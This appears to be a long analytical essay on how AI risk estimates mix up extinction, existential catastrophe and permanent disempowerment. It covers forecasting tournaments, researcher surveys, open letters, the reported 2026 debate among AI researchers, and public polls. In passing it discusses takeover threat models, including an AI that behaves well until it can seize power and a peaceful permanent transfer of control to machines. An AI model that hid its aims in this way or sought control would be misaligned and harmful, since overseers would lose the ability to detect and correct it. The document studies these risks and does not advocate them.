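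By the end of 2030, for example, we should know whether AI has caused the kind of event that LEAP's forecasters thought more likely than not by 2050. If several have happened by then, the forecasters were too optimistic. A low cut-off also helps regulators. Nobody could ever be punished under a law that applied only to extinction, whereas a law that applies at 51 casualties can make a company change its practices while there is still time.

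*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on how to run such tournaments, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most to governments may take decades to settle, by which time it may be too late to act. The paper recommends using a mix of questions so that the strengths of some make up for the weaknesses of others.

Small disasters are better evidence about large ones when both have the same causes. We can learn about pandemics from small epidemics because both spread from person to person. We can learn much less about an AI that plans to seize power from a hospital network that fails because of bad code. Such an AI would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a decade without disasters would be weak evidence of safety. A series of small disasters might even make a large one less likely, if governments responded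 as some of LEAP's forecasters expect.

If AI has a 0.47% chance of killing 10% of people by 2030, as AIRO's models estimate, its chance of killing everyone by then can't be higher, because any disaster that kills everyone also kills 10%. But the forecast doesn't set an upper limit on existential risk. The chance of a permanent takeover that killed no one could be 1% or 30% without changing the 0.47%.

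People who quote the numbers often lose track of whether they refer to extinction or to some other catastrophe. The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* lists a 2023 estimate of 10% to 25% by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Amodei was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation", which many people could survive.

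Even professional forecasters confuse these outcomes. The institute's announcement of AIRO opens by saying that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary wildly. It compares a 25% chance of "human extinction", which it attributes to Amodei, with the 2% chance that LEAP's experts gave for a catastrophe by 2050, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity. But the 25% comes from a remark Axios reported in 2025, in which Amodei gave that chance of things going "really, really badly". The announcement therefore presents a figure for an undefined bad outcome as a figure for extinction. Amodei may well be more worried than the experts, but these numbers can't show by how much.

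Disempowerment is the largest gap in the table. None of the laws or company rules would count a peaceful and permanent transfer of power to machines as a catastrophe in its own right, and most of the forecasting questions wouldn't either. This is partly because deaths and dollars are easy to count. But forecasters have made some progress with other measures. In wave 9, LEAP's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. The forecast used a published index of democracy to decide which countries count as authoritarian.

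A more relevant question in the 2023 study was in what year, if ever, AI would have at least as much power relative to humans as humans then had relative to other species. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that they would not necessarily regard this as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute has similarly acknowledged that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

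A narrower question might work better, because it could be answered without judging whether the result was good. A forecaster could ask whether, in a given five-year period, any large country will shut down an AI system that its government relies on and run the same services without it. But if no country tried, the result would not show whether countries had lost the ability to do this or saw no reason to.

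## What experts say when they warn of extinction

Members of a forecasting panel answer questions that someone else has carefully defined, but experts who warn the public choose their own words, often in an interview or a post on X, and seldom have room to define them. To compare two warnings, readers need to know which outcome each expert means, by what date, and what would have to happen first.

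The period a risk estimate covers and the conditions it assumes can change the number as much as the outcome it describes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that someone will build superintelligence within ten years, and a 40% chance that it would quickly kill everyone if they did. She could truthfully tell one journalist that the risk from superintelligence is 40% and another that it is 10%. A colleague who says 20% is more worried than she is if he means the next ten years, but less worried if he is assuming that someone builds superintelligence.

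### The survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. People usually quote its median result of 5%, which is easy to mistake for the chance of human extinction.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. In one, participants assumed that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%.

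For the second, each participant answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table's medians and means come from the 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Cause and deadline in the question | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
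|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Because the questions combine extinction with disempowerment, nobody can tell how a respondent would have divided the answer between them. Someone who answered 5% may have thought that extinction had nearly a 5% chance and that disempowerment without extinction was very unlikely, or the reverse. Extinction can't be more likely than the combined outcome, so if respondents were consistent, their median for extinction alone would have been 5% or less on the first question. It might have been 4% or 0.01%. AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% when asked about extinction separately, but they were different people and were forecasting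 only to 2100.

The word "similarly" also left respondents to decide how bad disempowerment must be to resemble extinction, so two people who agreed about what AI will do could still give different answers. Someone who thinks nothing is as severe as everyone dying might leave out a comfortable life under permanent AI rule, while someone who cares a great deal about self-government might include it.

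Grace and her colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment, since the answers to the two kinds of question were close. The medians were close, but the means were 14% to 19% for extinction or disempowerment and only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, although the second category sounds at least as wide. Perhaps people assign less to each option when they have to divide 100% among five. Or perhaps some respondents think permanent disempowerment would be bad but not extremely bad, in which case the answers about extinction or disempowerment reflect a good deal of worry about futures in which people survive.

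Another part of the survey weakly suggests the opposite, that researchers may worry more about violent outcomes than about losing influence. Participants rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The scenario in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh, and the one in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce people's role in decisions ranked tenth. But the ratings mix how bad a scenario would be with how likely it is, and neither scenario had to be permanent.

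The survey also shows how sensitive such answers are to wording. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of that outcome from loss of control can't be higher than its probability from AI advances in general. Yet the median was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the 2022 survey produced the same pattern. Naming a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine. If that can double a median, removing the words about disempowerment might also change it, and not necessarily by the amount we would logically expect.

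Some respondents may also have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but not impossible". Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with numbers, but this result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 2%.

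Critics have also objected to the framing, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects with the effective altruism movement's interest in speculative dangers. Critics think this interest distracts people from discrimination, lost privacy and other present harms. A related worry is that people who already feared AI were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that people who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. These are good answers to the worry about who took part, but they don't address the wording that joins extinction with permanent disempowerment. The last answer also raises another problem, since people who have barely thought about the subject may not have a clear idea of what permanent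 disempowerment would involve. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

Grace argues that the answers disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. She doesn't treat them as reliable forecasts. The question combines extinction with comparably bad outcomes, but that is good enough for her argument. About half the researchers see at least a 5% chance of such an outcome, so as a group they do not consider their work safe.

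AI Impacts has since surveyed 1,580 researchers for a 2024 edition, and it sums up their views in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Its questions stay almost identical from year to year, which makes it possible to track opinion. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But because the questions always join the two outcomes, the answers can't show whether researchers' worries are moving from one to the other.

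Other researchers have reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard before the event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had progressed rapidly in the more than two years since the 2023 survey. The organisers also added a remark in brackets about AI being "unimpeded", which presumably led people to imagine that nobody would slow it down. This new condition could raise the answers of people who expect governments to step in.

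### Open letters

Survey respondents are at least asked a question that calls for a number, but people who receive an open letter only decide whether to sign it. Signatories who disagree about nearly everything else can therefore support the same sentence.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The outcome is clear if "extinction" means human extinction in the ordinary sense, but the statement gives no date, probability or condition. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% over two centuries and someone who put it at 50% within ten years could both sign it in good conscience.

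In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement attributes the danger to superintelligence, not to AI in general, and its introduction mentions companies that aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It is less specific about the outcome. Its list of concerns starts with people becoming economically obsolete, continues through disempowerment and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, and ends with "even potential human extinction".

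A person who thought extinction was impossible could therefore sign the 2025 statement because they feared mass unemployment. Someone who feared extinction could sign the 2023 statement but refuse to sign the 2025 one because they thought a ban would fail. So the number of signatures on either statement doesn't measure how many people expect extinction.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 AI company employees signed in July 2026, avoids the word "extinction". The signatories warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support work on ways to slow it down. Some of them may believe that losing control would kill everyone, but they didn't have to agree on that to agree that companies and countries need a way to slow down together.

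Critics of the 2023 statement wanted to know how extinction would happen. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI who knows and respects many of the signatories writes that they had given no concrete scenario. "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations," he argues. The Center for AI Safety described eight kinds of risk elsewhere on its website, including manipulated news, oppressive regimes and people becoming unable to govern themselves. Only the use of AI for weapons seemed to him capable of wiping out the species, and even there he wanted more detail.

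He was right that most of these dangers don't lead to extinction in any obvious way. But an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, and a permanent inability to self-govern might be one too. The organisers were evidently worried about more than extinction, the word they used in their sentence. If they had written "existential catastrophe" instead, the warning would have matched the list better, but many readers would have needed the term explained.

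Researchers have since tried to supply the missing pathways. RAND tested three, and Critch and Tsimerman wrote five fictional ones. Some people who worry about AI reply that a detailed pathway is too much to ask for. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a reasonable reply if the warning is about losing control, because it concerns who would win a conflict. It is a much weaker argument for extinction, because knowing who will win doesn't tell us what the winner will do afterwards.

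### One researcher's separate estimates

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), said that people often asked him for his probability of a really bad outcome, and that the answer depended on which outcome they meant. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Chance | What makes up the total |
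|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from later AI that those systems build |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from mass death without one, 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

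Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, so he thought a takeover was about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them. More than half of his 46% estimate covers futures in which most people survive the first ten years but humanity loses control or ruins its prospects in some other way.

None of Christiano's three totals is a probability of extinction. When a reader asked what he meant by most people dying, he said more than half. About four billion people could survive such a disaster, far more than the tournament's limit of 5,000. Although he had set out to keep the outcomes apart, his original list called the 9% an "additional extinction probability" when he added up the third total. He told the reader that this was imprecise, and that he had assumed the chance of most people dying without a takeover was close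 to the chance of extinction.

Christiano also warned that his numbers were rough guesses that changed from day to day. Even so, choosing the number for the wrong outcome could easily introduce a larger error than his ordinary changes of mind. A journalist looking for his p(doom) could have chosen 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and the largest is about four times the smallest.

Christiano's public remarks in 2026 also distinguish losing control of AI from the deaths that could follow. As he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that September, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. "If that happens then most people could die," he added, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He thus described mass death as a possible result of losing control, not an expected one. Chivers (2026)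 reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he also saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Christiano's 22% chance of takeover allowed for the possibility that researchers would make AI safe in time, while his later expectation of takeover assumed that they hadn't, so he could have held both views at once. The phrase "very near term" is a clearer sign of growing alarm, because in 2023 he measured his estimates from the arrival of powerful AI and gave no date for it.

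### September 2026

Christiano joined an argument that had begun on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote in the same thread that AI's developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends.

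Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed, and he was well placed to know. Two days later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that whether they were right is a separate matter. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, was glad that Coxon had shown the public how people inside the companies think. But he considered extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy that takes attention away from harms AI is already causing.

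Less than 90 minutes after Coxon posted about his colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed what Coxon had said. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger's warning is one of the clearest any senior researcher has given. Hubinger estimates the chance that all humans will be dead by about 2036, which would be extinction in the strict sense. The estimate is unconditional, so it already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then. It is also much higher than most forecasts. The experts on the LEAP panel gave only a 2% chance that AI would kill even a tenth of humanity by 2050.

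Hubinger said that Coxon was correct, but their deadlines aren't quite the same. Coxon's colleagues thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is about four years away, and Coxon gave no probability. If Hubinger's risk were 10%, spread evenly over ten years, about 4.4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. He may well expect the danger to arrive earlier or later, but his post doesn't give a figure for 2030.

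Revkin (2026) reported the next day in *Are We Cooked?* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, had also endorsed the warning. Marks leads work on scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. He wrote of AI's potential to cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

Marks refers to "the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026) questioned the words in brackets, asking, "What outcomes are *similarly* bad to human extinction?" Researchers have suggested several, including a permanent dictatorship, a collapse from which nobody recovers and a world that AI controls forever. Whether any of these is as bad as extinction depends on whether one objects mainly to the killing or to the lost future. Marks's wording is useful because readers can see that he isn't worried only about extinction,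 but they can't tell what else he has in mind.

Benthall also shows why the evidence we need depends on the outcome we fear. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the thing exposed to it, and how vulnerable that thing is. If the worry is that AI will help someone design a virus that kills everyone, the relevant experts include epidemiologists. If the worry is that AI will dominate humanity, he would rather ask people who study how some groups have dominated others, or how easily people could cut off an AI system's supplies of energy and parts.

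His example of the second worry came from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. In a BBC interview the same week, he called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. But chickens are among the least endangered animals, with more than 20 billion alive at any time. People decide how they live and when they die, so the example illustrates disempowerment rather than extinction.

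Some of those who joined in were careful to distinguish extinction from other bad outcomes. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability for "literal extinction", but that AI could go badly for humanity in several ways and people would be lucky to avoid them all. His use of "literal" suggests that readers had come to expect a looser meaning of "extinction".

### How the coverage mixed the outcomes

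By the end of the week, Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views. The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) is fair, since Coxon had written that AI could "kill us all". But other headlines soon used the same language for statements it fit less well. The headline of Chivers's Semafor article refers to a warning of human extinction, but the summary quotes Christiano on the irreversible loss of control. Zeteo's article describes its nine experts as warning that AI "could kill us all very soon", but one of them, Wolfe, had declined to give a probability of extinction.

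The table compares some of the warnings that appeared together in news reports. The entry for Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Who | Outcome | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on his colleagues' beliefs | AI kills everyone | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within ten years |
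| Hinton | Human extinction | 10%, or 10–20% | None reported |
| Nanda | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "Very near term" |
| Dario Amodei, in 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None reported |

Axios defended Hubinger against the charge that he had blundered or was seeking publicity before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It argued that influential people had held his position for years, citing Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%, and Amodei's 25%. The article quotes Amodei accurately, but by presenting him as agreeing with Hubinger, it encourages readers to think that Amodei considers extinction more likely than Hinton does.

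We can't tell from the figures whether Amodei or Hinton is more worried about extinction. If all 25 of Amodei's percentage points were for extinction, he would be more worried than Hinton, but if only 5 were, and the rest were for disasters that many people survive, he would be less worried.

Scribner (2026) handles the problem better in a second Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He says that doom is "in the eye of the beholder", and that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. But he then lists estimates from Musk, Amodei, Hinton and others, one as high as 99.99%. He doesn't explain which meaning each person had in mind, so readers can't tell which estimates are comparable.

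Scribner also quotes Hinton himself as saying that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Nobody has observed an AI causing an extinction, so there are no past cases to count, and she doesn't think averaging many hunches improves them.

She is right that these numbers aren't based on the kind of data used to estimate the risk of a plane crash. Her article also shows how quickly their meaning can change as people repeat them. She defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then lists Amodei at 10–25%, although he was describing the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. She correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as covering the next decade, but a few lines later reports it as a greater than 10% chance "that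 AI will destroy us by 2030". Moving his deadline forward by about six years makes his claim considerably stronger. Replacing the hunches with better forecasts wouldn't prevent mistakes like these.

### The same word in different senses

Shendruk also describes "x-risk" as insiders' jargon for existential risk and treats it as the risk that AI kills everyone. Many people now use the word this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers tells readers that he will use "x-risk" to mean only the risk of extinction from AI.

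Gowers's definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it leaves out disasters that people survive and dangers other than AI. But he states it at the start and reasons consistently with it. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce x-risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average, which is roughly 0.1% of the people now alive. This calculation works for extinction but would not work for existential risk in the wider sense, because preventing a takeover in which nobody dies might save no lives, however much it did for the future.

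Readers can still be misled when writers use different terms for the same scenarios. Gowers describes Critch and Tsimerman's paper as a list of ways AI might kill us all, with "extinction scenarios" in each class. But the paper's own term, "omnicide", also covers the killing of almost everyone.

Most writers don't define their terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked at how both sides of the debate use them. They found that Yoshua Bengio, who warns about AI and is one of the most cited researchers in the field, seemed to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues used "catastrophic" and "existential" in an overview of catastrophic AI risks without explaining how the two differ.

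Critics were no clearer. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" when he argued for focusing on more immediate problems. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, in a book that criticises the focus on existential risk, moved between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. These are a few prominent examples rather than a systematic count, so they show that people on both sides do this, but not how common it is.

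Undefined terms can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, while Christiano warns that people may soon lose control of AI permanently. Both could be right, since an AI might take control in 2029 and leave billions of people alive. They probably do disagree about how capable AI will soon become, but a debate about whether "extinction" is coming wouldn't reveal that.

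Swoboda and colleagues propose that in debates about AI, people should understand existential risk mainly as the risk of human extinction. They know that philosophers such as Ord use the term more broadly, but argue that current discussions are mostly about extinction. Their proposal would bring the term closer to what newcomers expect. But a permanent takeover that people survive would lose its usual name, although it is one of the outcomes that Christiano and many other researchers fear most. The new definition also could not change what earlier forecasters meant. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI would still include futures in which people survive, and readers who had learned the new definition would be more likely to misread his estimate.

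## How the public understands the words, and which words to use

Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" only for extinction. This would help only if readers knew what "extinction" meant and didn't read anything else into it. Psychologists and pollsters have learned a fair amount about how people think of the end of humanity, but they have done much less to compare the terms.

### Parfit's comparison, put to the public

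Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain about a version of Parfit's two wars. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%.

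Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and the death of everyone as the worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Only 23% of the people who read this basic version did so. The researchers randomly gave everyone else one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. A third reminded readers to think about the long term and explained that humanity might recover if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. The last described a wonderful future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died.

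The team repeated the whole study with 855 Americans. They gave a shorter version to Oxford students and to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
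| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Infertility instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit correctly guessed that most people would disagree with him. But a short reminder of the long term roughly doubled the share who agreed with him in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and often don't think about the lost future unless someone mentions it. The zebra and infertility results support this, since both variations make the immediate suffering less vivid. In America, though, the effect of infertility was small enough that it could be due to chance.

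The 77% is harder to interpret. People who read the wonderful-future version were told that the survivors would recover, while people who read the basic version had to guess. If 80% of people died today, 1.6 billion would be left, about as many as were alive in 1900. Someone who doubted that the survivors could rebuild might share Parfit's values and still think the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. In a separate study by the same team, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so their answers about a utopia may not show how they judge the loss of the future they expect.

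### What people picture

The basic version of the question said that everyone dies, without using the word "extinction". Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) used the word in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and also asked people what they had in mind. Most had assumed a catastrophe that involves a great deal of suffering and kills every living human. They were roughly evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual.

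People seem to understand "extinction" in close to its strict sense, but they also imagine a painful disaster, which the strict definition doesn't require. A reader who sees the word in a headline about AI taking permanent control will probably picture the wrong event.

People care about more than the deaths. When Coleman and colleagues listed possible reasons why extinction would be bad, the most popular included the pain of the people who die, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. This fits the effect of the reminder in the earlier study. Many people care about the lost future once someone mentions it, but a warning that says only "extinction" may not make them think of it.

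The median American in the 2026 paper put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. The median Chinese participant said 15%, but the samples were small and the difference may be due to chance. Such answers are easy to change. In one experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on weighing probabilities against consequences lowered the median American estimate from 12% to 5%.

How highly people prioritize preventing extinction also depends on how the question is asked. About 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought extinction would need a 30% chance of happening this century to deserve first place. Someone with that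 view could believe Hubinger's warning of a chance above 10% and still want the government to put healthcare first.

### Do warnings distract people from other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings of extinction distract from harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

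Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

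The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the paper's best evidence of distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Whatever they had read, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

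Hoes and Gilardi give good reason to doubt that worrying about extinction makes readers stop worrying about faked videos. But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. And even if a person can worry about two things at once, a parliament has limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

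Swoboda and colleagues examine the criticism that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI and lets technology executives dominate the debate. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused it. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people both more eager to invest in AI and more afraid of it.

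The experiments can't show whether a writer should say "existential" or "extinction", because the groups read entirely different stories, with headlines about a harmless chatbot or a machine that kills everyone, rather than the same story with one word changed.

### From 27% to 73%

Polls come closer to comparing the terms, because pollsters have asked similar questions in different words. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In early 2026, YouGov asked a similar question about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% were concerned.

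The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

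Only one of these surveys asked the same people about two outcomes. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. In it, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it.

| Poll | What might happen | Answers counted | Share |
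|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI causes the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | AI destroys humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| The same survey | Humans can no longer control AI | Very or somewhat likely | 63% |
| YouGov, February and March 2026 | A technology causes the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
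| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | Advanced AI destroys humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI threatens human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The lowest and highest figures come from polls published less than four months apart. Some people may have changed their minds after the September warnings, but the polls also asked different questions, which could account for much of the gap. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could tell The Argument's pollsters that extinction isn't likely, Public First that the risk is significant, and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned.

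"Concerned" is a particularly ambiguous word. Some people may answer according to how likely they think the disaster is, and others according to how terrible it would be. "Could potentially threaten", the phrase in Quinnipiac's summary, is also a much weaker claim than "will cause", partly because people might overcome a threat to human survival.

In the Yahoo News survey, more respondents thought that losing control of AI was likely than thought the destruction of humanity was, as one would expect if some people think humanity could lose control and survive. Between 10% and 47% of respondents, depending on how the answers overlapped, thought that losing control was likely but the destruction of humanity was not. Neither question distinguished permanent from temporary loss of control, so the answers don't show how many people expect permanent disempowerment.

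The meaning can also change when the media report a poll. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* says the Politico poll was about the odds that AI will lead to the extinction of humanity. Public First had asked respondents about AI destroying humanity. Many of them may have understood that as extinction, but "destroy" can mean less, as when people say that a war destroyed a country though most of its inhabitants are still alive.

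Other polls from the autumn of 2026 use still broader terms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from one accident to everyone's death. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who think so at 64%. Someone could agree because they fear extinction or losing their job.

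Polls that repeat a question in the same words are better evidence of a change in opinion. YouGov found that the share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race had already risen during 2025. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The wording can't explain that difference, since both groups answered the same question.

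A high figure also doesn't mean that people will act on the fear. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. These voters may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or may have said "likely" without much thought.

People's answers can shift quickly when they think about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among 89 people who attended the Harvard event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

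### An experiment on the words alone

None of the poll questions in the table uses the word "existential", and researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that changes only the term. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Coleman and colleagues call for a related one, which would compare questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause.

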